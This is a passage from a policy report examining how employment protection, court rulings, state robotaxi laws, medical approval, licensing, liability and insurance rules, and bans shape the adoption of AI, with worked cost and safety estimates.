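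The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The coefficient for dismissal rules stays between about −0.4 and −0.7 whichever country Cette and colleagues leave out. It shrinks to −0.33 without oil refining, a small industry with unusual data. It shrinks to −0.19 when they replace the single value for the rules from before the period with older values that change from year to year. That is only about a third of the main estimate, though Cette and colleagues regard the results as qualitatively unchanged.

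The evidence on the other regulations is less reliable. Rules that limit competition in energy, transport, communications, retail and business services can make AI more expensive for the firms that buy from those industries. Their link with AI use is weak, and it disappears when only the 2025 data are used. The figure for digital-market rules depends heavily on a few unusual countries, because most of the 15 countries had similar rules in 2018. When Cette and colleagues average those rules over 2018 to 2023, the link with extensive AI use is not distinguishable from zero.

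Asked why they did not use AI, close to a fifth of firms cited missing skills or data, about a tenth cited legal, ethical or privacy concerns, and 4% cited cost. Low adoption was most clearly linked to legal and ethical worries before 2025, and to problems with data, skills and systems in 2025. But firms could not name dismissal rules, because the survey's list of eight possible obstacles did not include them.

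### Does job security help firms use AI?

The OECD's *Economic Outlook* for 2025 called strict employment protection potentially a key reason why continental Europe lags behind the United States in high technology. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, disputes this in *Employment Protection Works*. It attributes the gap in AI investment to America's larger venture-capital industry, stronger links between universities and business, and public funding of research. It adds that countries with very different dismissal rules have similarly low AI investment.

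That is a good argument about who builds AI, but a weaker one about who uses it, because a hotel chain doesn't need venture capital to buy a booking system. If countries with loose rules also invest little, loose rules are not enough to attract investment, but strict rules could still discourage it.

TUAC's argument about skills is more directly relevant to adoption. Workers who expect to stay have a reason to learn things that are useful only at their current employer, such as how its databases fit together, and the employer has a reason to pay for training it won't lose to a rival. Where protection is weak, workers look for other jobs as insurance against dismissal, and firms spend more on recruitment. To support the link between job security and skills, TUAC cites research by the economists Acemoglu and Pischke. Cette and colleagues also cite them when they say that employment protection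 could in theory help firms absorb AI.

If TUAC is right about training, the estimate by Cette and colleagues is too pessimistic. They compare industries with the same level of training and specialist staff, so their estimate leaves out any benefit that dismissal rules bring by encouraging training. They cannot tell from their data how large that benefit is.

Neither side has cleanly tested whether dismissal rules slow AI adoption. Cette and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces, but does not eliminate, the risk of mistaking another cause for the effect of these rules. Some other feature of strict countries, such as weaker management, might do more harm in industries with high turnover, which would look exactly like an effect of dismissal law. TUAC relies on general research about tenure and training and does not compare AI use under different rules.

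A change in the law would be more informative, and Italy made one in 2015, when it weakened employment protection for firms with more than 15 employees. TUAC reports an OECD finding that productivity in those firms then rose by an average of 1% a year for five years, while labour's share of income fell by up to 0.7%. TUAC uses this to argue that employers took the gains. But the finding also counts against its claim that weaker protection won't raise productivity. The study doesn't show whether new technology contributed to the productivity gains.

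Countries can also protect workers without protecting each job. Denmark makes restructuring relatively cheap for employers and spends heavily on unemployment support and help finding new work. Canton favours this arrangement, known as flexicurity, because it moves part of the cost of dismissal from firms to taxpayers. Danish firms therefore have less reason to avoid AI.

### Chinese rulings on replacement by AI

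Courts can raise the cost of dismissal without a new law. In April 2026 the Intermediate People's Court in Hangzhou, a centre of China's AI industry, published a ruling in favour of a man it named only as Zhou. Zhou had checked language models' answers for a technology company until AI took over the work. KPBS's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that the company offered him a lower position with a 40% pay cut and ended his contract when he refused.

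Chinese law allows an employer to end a contract when a major change in circumstances makes it impossible to continue. The court found that replacement by AI did not meet this condition, that the company was neither downsizing nor in difficulty, and that the pay cut was unreasonable. In 2025, an arbitration panel in Beijing had reasoned similarly about a worker who mapped data, calling the switch to AI a business choice whose cost the employer could not pass on to the worker. *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI but employees remain anxious* (Pak, 2026) reports that a court in Guangzhou ruled for a graphic designer whom AI had replaced, in the summer of 2026.

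These rulings make it more expensive to dismiss people whose work AI takes over, but they don't forbid companies to automate. Zhou earned 300,000 yuan a year, and the company first offered him 311,695 yuan to leave, according to EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). Jungco's *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* (2026) reports that the court ordered the company to pay more than 260,000 yuan. If that came on top of the first offer, as Zhou's claim for additional compensation suggests, his dismissal cost about 1.9 years' pay instead of one. That is still less than Canton's estimate for the Netherlands.

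An employer can avoid the extra cost by offering the worker a comparable job or agreeing terms with them. There is no sign yet that the rulings have slowed adoption, and NPR (2026) describes Chinese firms as adopting AI on a far larger scale than American ones. The rulings protect only people who already have a job. When one of Zhou's former colleagues resigns, the company can give the work to AI and hire nobody, and a new firm can use AI from the start without dismissing anyone. In Canton's survey, start-ups were 17 percentage points more likely than other firms to use AI.

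## Why do driverless taxis run in some cities and not in others?

The effect of dismissal law is hard to isolate because the law differs only between countries. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, allow a fairer comparison. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses much the same cars and software in every American city it serves, while the rules vary by state. The comparison is still imperfect because Waymo chooses where to launch and has reason to prefer places with favourable laws, mild weather and plenty of customers.

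### Where the cars run

Waymo has about 4,000 driverless cars, up from 700 in early 2025 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). It opened service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities by the count in Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. By late November, Waymo's paid appeal to Illinois voters, *It’s time to bring safer rides to Illinois* (Capitol Fax, 2026), advertised service in 15 cities.

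In June, Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week (Popa, 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*). Figures published by California's regulator show 1,528,823 driverless rides in that state in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Bloomberg estimates that the fleet has more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). By these estimates, California has over half the fleet, and each car there gives at most about 24 rides a day.

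Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). While cars are scarce, a ban in one city mostly sends them to another and barely changes the national total. Bans limit how widely robotaxis can eventually be adopted, but adoption is still far below that limit. Robotaxis had less than 1% of the American ride-hailing market in 2025, and Goldman Sachs expects about 8% by 2030. But nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If that means Waymo is running short of riders in the cities it already serves, bans elsewhere will start to slow its growth sooner.

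### Three levels of permission

The federal government regulates the vehicle. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for parts such as brakes and mirrors, but it does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. States regulate driving, including insurance and whether a car may operate with nobody at the wheel. Cities regulate taxis and streets, unless the state takes that power away.

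Driverless taxis run in some cities and not in others because states have different rules and give their cities different amounts of say. Federal standards are the same everywhere, so they cannot explain why Waymo serves Austin but not Boston. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals, so the federal standards written for ordinary cars do not block them.

| Place | Who decides | Waymo's position in late 2026 |
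|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Two state agencies | Open, more than 1,200 cars |
| Los Angeles | Two state agencies | Open, more than 900 cars |
| Phoenix | State, with few conditions | Open, more than 500 cars |
| Austin | State, which bars city rules | Open, more than 300 cars |
| Denver | State | Open since September, dozens of cars |
| Chicago | State, where a pilot bill has stalled | People drive the cars to map streets |
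| Minneapolis | No state law, and a city trying to write its own | People drive the cars in tests |
| Boston | State, whose governor dropped a bill's enabling clause | No service |
| New York City | State and city | No service |

Robotaxis can operate despite strict rules and local opposition. California has the largest fleet, even though it requires a company to get one permit to run without a driver and another to charge passengers. San Francisco officials objected in 2023 when companies wanted to expand paid driverless rides, but the state regulator approved the expansion. California has a set procedure that companies can complete, and the city has no veto.

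### Cars without pedals

Federal standards matter more to companies whose cars have no controls for a human driver. Amazon's Zoox builds a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA gave Zoox the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to the magazine Reason. The exemption lasts two years and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Until then Zoox could only demonstrate its cars, and it gave free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco.

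The cap would not have slowed Waymo so far, even if it had applied. Waymo added about 3,300 cars in roughly twenty months, or some 2,000 a year. Its reported plan for 2027 would add 12,000, nearly five times the cap. An exemption is therefore enough to start a business but not to run one at the scale Waymo is planning.

On 3 September 2026, without waiting for an exemption, Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in a few Cybercabs, which also lack pedals and a steering wheel. It told NHTSA that the cars met every applicable standard, but NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) examines how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to such a car. If NHTSA accepts Tesla's reasoning, other companies could use it to avoid the cap.

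NHTSA is also changing the standards. In June it proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles while still requiring them to brake as well as other cars. It began eight such rulemakings within a year, including ones on windscreen wipers, lights and mirrors. The old standards stay in force until it finishes changing them, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

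None of these standards covers how well a car drives itself. NHTSA wants to add standards that do, starting with a list of "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A federal vehicle standard overrides state standards on the same aspect of performance, so states could lose some of their power over how the cars drive. They could probably still refuse to license a paid service.

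### Where politics has kept the cars out

Waymo's permits to test in New York City, the country's largest ride-hailing market, lapsed in 2026. In January Governor Kathy Hochul proposed legalising commercial trials of driverless taxis in the rest of the state, but withdrew the plan a month later. Popa attributes the deadlock to the city's mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions.

In Massachusetts, an economic development bill included a clause that would have legalised driverless ride services. The governor's office removed it in the spring, after objections from the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers in the state. The *Boston Globe* reported the removal only at the end of November, as Wilkins (2026) recounts in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*.

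The Illinois bill would allow only a pilot with a limited number of cars. *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that it was still in the House Rules Committee in mid-November. The service workers' union SEIU opposes the bill and estimates that each driverless car replaces about four jobs. That looks high for full-time jobs. At California's rate, a car gives about 170 rides a week. A driver who completes two rides an hour gives 80 in a forty-hour week, so one car does the work of about two full-time drivers. The union's figure could be right if many of the drivers work part-time.

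Minneapolis tried to regulate robotaxis after they had arrived. Its council passed an ordinance requiring each one to carry a licensed driver as a safety monitor, who would have access to the controls and earn at least the minimum wage. At about $16 an hour, a monitor for sixteen hours a day costs $256, or nearly $11 a ride if the car gives 24 rides a day. The ordinance would have allowed robotaxis but removed most of the financial reason to run them. Mayor Jacob Frey called it a back-door ban and vetoed it. On 15 October, seven council members voted to override him, but nine votes were needed (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026). Supporters have promised to try again.

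The drivers' unions won where robotaxis could not operate until the law changed, because they only had to stop a bill, as in New York, Massachusetts and Illinois. They lost where they needed to change the law themselves, as in Minneapolis, where even a majority of the council was not enough to pass a bill. A state's existing law therefore matters a great deal, even if it was written before many people cared about the subject. In 2017, when robotaxis were not yet competing with drivers in Texas, the state barred its cities from regulating driverless cars.

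Public opinion makes it easy to stop a bill that would allow driverless taxis. In a Pew survey from February 2026 that Rogelberg cites, 71% of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Few of them have ridden in one, and voters can't get used to the cars in a state that doesn't allow them.

### Law or snow?

All the blocked cities also get snow. Robotaxis started in the Sun Belt, where the roads are rarely icy, and Waymo is only now testing its technology in northern states like Illinois, as Krohe (2026) points out in *Where to?*. The states with the most welcoming laws also tend to have the mildest winters. Simply comparing open and closed cities would therefore attribute to the law some delay that the weather caused.

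A robotaxi service can start only when it is both legal and technically ready, so the law causes delay only from the day the cars are ready. If a city allows robotaxis in 2027 but they cannot handle its winters until 2028, the law has not delayed the service.

For most of the history of driverless cars, legal permission came before the technology was ready. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo. Arizona welcomed tests from 2015 and explicitly allowed cars with no driver in 2018, but Waymo did not open driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix until October 2020. Waymo still cannot do everything an ordinary taxi does. In 2026 it recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway driving after some had driven through construction zones at speed.

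Recent launches show how long Waymo takes to open in a city when the law allows it. Waymo announced its moves into Tampa and Minneapolis on the same day in November 2025. Tampa had public driverless rides less than ten months later, while the cars in Minneapolis still have people at the wheel. In Chicago, Waymo began mapping the streets in February 2026. At Tampa's pace it would have opened there around December 2026, so the stalled bill has caused almost no delay yet. New York gave Waymo its first testing permit in August 2025. At the same pace, public rides would have begun there by about June 2026, so the delay is already around half a year.

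These are upper limits, because they assume that the cars could already cope with a northern winter. Denver will test that assumption, since it has snow and a law that allows the service, and this is the cars' first winter there with paying passengers. If they keep running through it, the delay in Chicago and New York from then on will be almost entirely political.

### Trucks and foreign cities

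Differing state laws are a bigger problem for trucks than for taxis, because a taxi can make money within a single city such as Phoenix, while a long-distance truck needs permission in every state it crosses. There are no federal rules for driverless trucks, and deployment is growing quickly while states write their own, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Jenkins, 2026). In August 2026 the Teamsters union sued California's motor vehicle department over its new regulations. California's rules can also hold up freight bound for other states, because its ports serve much of the country.

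Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets one national safety test, which requires driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In the United States, each state decides whether the technology is safe enough. To run a taxi-like service in Britain, a company also needs a permit, and the local taxi-licensing authority must consent. This gives British cities a veto that San Francisco and Austin lack. Waymo plans to launch in London, as well as in Munich and Singapore.

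### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

Safety is the official reason for most of these rules, and the evidence on it has become much stronger. Waymo's published comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. They had 0.01 crashes per million miles that caused a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the estimated 0.21 for human drivers. The figures include all crashes of each type, whoever caused them.

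Waymo produced these numbers itself, and they depend on how it estimated the rate for human drivers. Waymo has to report even minor contact to the federal government, while people often don't report crashes to the police. It therefore raised its estimate of the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which are often the parts with the most crashes.

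In *Rise of the machines*, a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged which driverless crashes in federal reports a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They then compared the rate of those crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas and years. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. The study was independent of Waymo, except that some of the mileage data came from the company.

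The two comparisons give very different results for San Francisco. IIHS found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Waymo's data, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of the five areas, at 90%. Both results could be correct, because IIHS also counted minor crashes and used data only up to 2024. But Waymo's estimate of the crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco is more than twice its estimate for Los Angeles, so much of the 90% depends on whether the San Francisco estimate is right.

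IIHS lists other limits, which the Chinese technology site 快科技 summarises in *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026). Waymo did not drive on freeways in the years studied. Half of its crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Its cars are often empty, so there are fewer people inside to be hurt. In Austin they crashed slightly more often than people did, though over very few miles. Waymo's newer data for Austin, from 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes.

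Insurers want more evidence before they charge less for driverless miles. An insurance trade association said that insurers still lack credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). Evidence on deaths is especially limited. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have only about three over the total distance in Waymo's record, which is too few to show whether the cars prevent deaths as well as they prevent injuries.

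Crash rates also don't measure much of what critics complain about. Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to stop for school buses, and they blocked streets in San Francisco when a power cut knocked out traffic lights in December 2025. In July 2026 NHTSA told developers to stop their cars obstructing emergency crews. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance may do serious harm without hitting anything, and that harm would not appear in either comparison. San Francisco's mayor, who had welcomed Waymo, now supports a bill in Congress to curb such behaviour (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

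These failures are worse than similar mistakes by people because the cars run the same software. A power cut that would confuse a few human drivers can stop every car in the fleet at once. The problem therefore grows with the fleet, but a software update can also fix it in every car.

### The cost of waiting

In 2017, Kalra and Groves of the research organisation RAND asked how safe driverless cars should be before governments allow them. *The Enemy of Good* compared releasing the cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the futures they modelled, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands.

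The logic is easy to repeat with recent figures. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. If driverless cars take over a share s of all miles and are safer by a fraction r, they save

39,000 × s × r

lives a year. With 10% of miles, cars that are 10% safer save 390 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer save 3,510. Suppose the better cars are five years away. If the early cars never improve, releasing them saves 1,950 lives during the wait, but the better cars then make up that difference in under eight months. If the early cars improve steadily and also become 90% safer by year five, releasing them early saves about 9,750 lives in those five years, and a country that waits never catches up. The case for early release therefore depends on cars continuing to improve once they are in use.

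Waymo's record suggests that its cars are already much more than 10% safer than human drivers, so whether they are safe enough is no longer the main question. In cities that don't allow robotaxis, the main obstacle now is the lack of a political agreement, and the cars improve elsewhere in the meantime. How much a city loses by waiting depends on what the robotaxis would replace.

If New York had 1,200 robotaxis, as the San Francisco area does, and each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would drive 60 million miles a year in total. At Waymo's average crash rates, they would have 186 fewer injury crashes a year than human drivers over the same distance, including 12 fewer with a serious injury or death. But if half of those miles were driven without passengers, and each ride replaced a trip in someone's own car, the robotaxis would replace only 30 million miles of human driving. They would then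 prevent about 73 injury crashes a year, about six of them serious.

With the IIHS figure for San Francisco, the result could even reverse. Cars that crash 35% less often per mile but drive twice as many miles for the same trips would have 30% more crashes in total. Ordinary taxis also drive around empty, so a direct comparison with them would be more favourable to robotaxis. Still, cutting empty miles might improve safety as much as better software would.

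Delaying driverless taxis causes few deaths at present. Waymo's fleet drives perhaps 200 million miles a year, over which human drivers would have two or three fatal accidents. But if driverless cars eventually take over 10% of American miles, and reduce deaths by 68%, the reduction IIHS found for crashes, each year of delay in reaching that point would mean about 2,650 more deaths.

Releasing robotaxis early can also slow their spread if the release goes badly. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the service.

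## What do safety rules, licences and liability stop AI from doing?

A company that wants AI to treat patients has to satisfy several institutions, whereas a robotaxi company needs permission for one kind of machine to do one job. A regulator decides whether the company may sell the product, and a licensing board decides who may act on the product's advice. Courts decide who pays for mistakes, and insurers decide whether to pay for care the AI gives without a clinician. A legislature can also ban the use outright. In the adoption condition, approval and liability raise costs, while licensing and insurance rules reduce the gain by limiting how much paid work the AI can take over.

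### Approval and the sepsis alarm

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease. For most AI devices, the developer only has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device needs its own evidence. In 2018 the FDA authorised the system now called LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It was the first AI device that could make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. In a trial with 900 patients, it found about 87% of those with the eye disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it.

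FDA approval covers a particular use, which suits an eye test better than a language model that a doctor can ask anything. Models also change every few months, but the FDA now lets developers agree with it in advance on changes they can make without applying again. Congress has exempted some software that advises clinicians, provided the clinicians can check the reasons for the advice. This gives developers an incentive to keep a clinician involved even if the software would work without one.

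Epic's sepsis predictor is a good example of why regulators want outside tests. Hundreds of hospitals used it without any FDA review. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The tool missed two thirds of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It raised alarms in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. It caught only 183 of the patients it could have helped most, those whose doctors had not already given antibiotics in time.

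The Michigan team needed only the hospital's existing records to test Epic's tool. Such a test is a small burden compared with more than 6,000 false alarms at a single hospital. Epic later revised the tool.

Approval can also increase adoption when buyers cannot judge quality themselves. Suppose half of all diagnostic tools each bring a hospital $100,000 a year and the other half each cost it $120,000 in errors and wasted time. A hospital that cannot tell them apart expects to lose $10,000 on a purchase, so it buys none. If a regulator removes the bad tools and approval adds $20,000 to the price of the good ones, the hospital buys one and gains $80,000. But if hospitals could run the Michigan test themselves before buying, waiting for approval would only delay the good tools.

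### Who may prescribe?

Even a very accurate AI system cannot do everything a doctor does. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

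A doctor may use AI to suggest a diagnosis or draft a treatment plan, but state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains. AI can therefore improve a doctor's decisions without greatly reducing the number of doctors a clinic needs.

The study also doesn't show that patients could do without the doctor. In a simulated case, anyone who asks gets the relevant facts, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in Britain. Language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them. Those models date from 2024. Newer ones ask better questions but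 still depend on what the patient tells them.

Utah has relaxed its prescribing rules through a "regulatory sandbox", which allows officials to waive laws for AI companies. Since January 2026, an AI service called Doctronic has been able to renew prescriptions there. Patients choose from about 190 medicines, answer some questions and pay $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* does not allow the AI to start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs.

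Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription is sent, and the next 1,000 after it is sent. The AI then works alone and calls in a clinician only when its own rules require it.

The company wants to reach that stage because doctors' time is expensive. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, a one-minute review costs $2.50 of the $4 fee, and a two-minute review costs $5, more than the fee itself. Renewals at this price make financial sense only if most need no doctor.

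The service received only 2,317 requests from January to September, or about eight a day, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In July, doctors were still reviewing every refill. With so few requests, no more than nine groups of medicines could have reached 250 by September.

Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. But Nonalgorithmic reports that in 13 of the renewals doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's results for the state. The largest concern is that the AI may lack relevant patient information. Some of the medicines require regular blood tests, and researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found no public evidence that the system can access the results. A fair test would compare the AI's renewals with ordinary ones, which busy doctors may also approve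 without looking closely at the patient's record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) takes up this comparison and considers whether to make access to health records a condition of the pilot.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the reply from DOPL and OAIP (2026), the two state offices responsible. The board called for the state to halt the pilot, but in October the state approved three more, covering first prescriptions for acne, refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). All three could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for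 drug management, women's health* (2026). The Doctronic agreement lasts twelve months, so it expires around the start of January 2027 unless the state extends it.

Doctors know things about prescribing that AI officials may not, but they also have an interest in keeping the work for themselves. The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict of interest in 2015, when it ruled that antitrust law applied to North Carolina's dental board, whose practising dentists had driven cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market. A licensing board's objection to AI is therefore weak evidence of danger unless it comes with evidence of harm to patients.

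### Legal advice

Most American states also allow only licensed lawyers to practise law. In 2023 DoNotPay, a company, planned to have AI feed arguments through an earpiece to a defendant in traffic court. It dropped the plan after its founder said that state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. The Federal Trade Commission later made the company pay $193,000 because it had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the product was as good as a human lawyer.

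In England, anyone may give legal advice, but only authorised people and firms may carry out certain activities, such as conducting litigation. In 2025 the solicitors' regulator authorised Garfield AI, a firm that uses AI to recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Its simplest letter costs £2. The firm's solicitors remain responsible for its work, but they don't have to do it all themselves. The firm can therefore pass on much more of the saving from AI than it could if only lawyers were allowed to give legal advice.

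### Who pays for a mistake?

If a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can blame a licensed, insured person. If Doctronic's AI does so in Utah, the responsibility could lie with the developer, the doctor who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy or even the patient. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but its terms of service cap damages and require arbitration. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar, says the courts have not settled who pays for such errors, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them (Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*).

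This uncertainty can stop a project that would be profitable under a clear rule. Suppose a hospital saves $20 a scan when AI reads images without a doctor, and one scan in 50,000 leads to a payout of $500,000. The expected cost of errors is $10 a scan. The hospital gains $10 a scan whether it pays for the errors itself or the developer pays and raises its price by $10. But if neither knows who will have to pay, the developer may raise its price by $10 while the hospital also sets aside $10, which uses up the $20 saving.

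Insurers can make this worse by refusing to cover the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has since January 2026 offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The EU has moved more of the cost to developers. Its new product liability rules treat software as a product, so injured people will have to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that the developer was careless. The rules apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

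Doctors can also run a legal risk by disagreeing with AI. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) asked American adults to judge a hypothetical lawsuit over a missed brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56% sided with the patient, compared with 73% when AI had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had not. This gives doctors a reason to avoid such tools, or to follow the AI even when they suspect it is wrong.

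### Who pays if no clinician acts?

American insurers mostly pay for individual services, which can make automation unprofitable however cheap it is. Suppose a clinic receives $40 for interpreting an image and spends $30 on the doctor's time, and AI could do the work for $1. If the insurer pays only when a doctor interprets the image, a clinic that automates saves $29 but loses the $40 fee. It would lose money even if the software were free and perfect. A hospital that receives a fixed sum for each patient doesn't have this problem, because it keeps whatever it saves.

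The FDA authorised LumineticsCore in 2018, but AI eye tests of its kind had no permanent billing code until 2021. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2023) searched 11 billion American insurance claims for uses of AI. Between 2018 and mid-2023, they found 15,097 claims for these eye tests and 67,306 for software that assesses heart disease. Other AI procedures were much rarer. Claims data leave out software that hospitals buy from their own budgets, but the low count for eye tests suggests that approval and a billing code are not enough for a device to spread widely.

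Insurers have a reason to be cautious about covering automated tests, because a clinic that spends $1 on a test and earns $40 from it has an incentive to test everybody. Insurers could avoid this by paying less for these tests, but a price close to the running cost would make it hard for the developer to recover what it spent on trials.

### Why are there still so many radiologists?

By mid-2025 the FDA had listed over 1,200 approved AI devices, about three quarters of them for radiology. But in 2025 American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, and radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training them.

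Legal rules are one of the things that limit how much work AI can save. US federal law, for instance, requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but in a trial with more than 100,000 women, AI decided which ones needed only one reader. Screening with AI took 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so the same system would save them no readings unless the law changed.

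The law is only part of the explanation. Many approved tools look for a single condition, and Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. Licensing and payment rules will matter more as AI becomes able to do the whole job, because they will then protect tasks that hospitals could otherwise automate.

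### Bans on therapy and classroom use

In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy to the public and barred licensed therapists from letting AI conduct therapy or make treatment decisions on its own. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and, with some conditions, notes. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Slingshot AI responded by blocking its therapy app, Ash, in the state.

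The argument for the ban is that a chatbot can seriously harm someone in a crisis, and families have sued AI companies over suicides. But some of these products may work, which is an argument against banning them. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression, much more than among people on a waiting list. The trial did not compare the chatbot with a human therapist, and staff monitored its messages, so it is good evidence for allowing supervised use but not for letting any company sell an AI therapist.

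The Illinois ban also leaves people free to discuss their problems with general-purpose chatbots not sold as therapy. If they do, the ban has kept out products designed for therapy and left people using ones that may be less suitable.

The two largest American school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York had already blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023, but reversed that decision four months later. Neither district can control how students use AI on their own phones at home.

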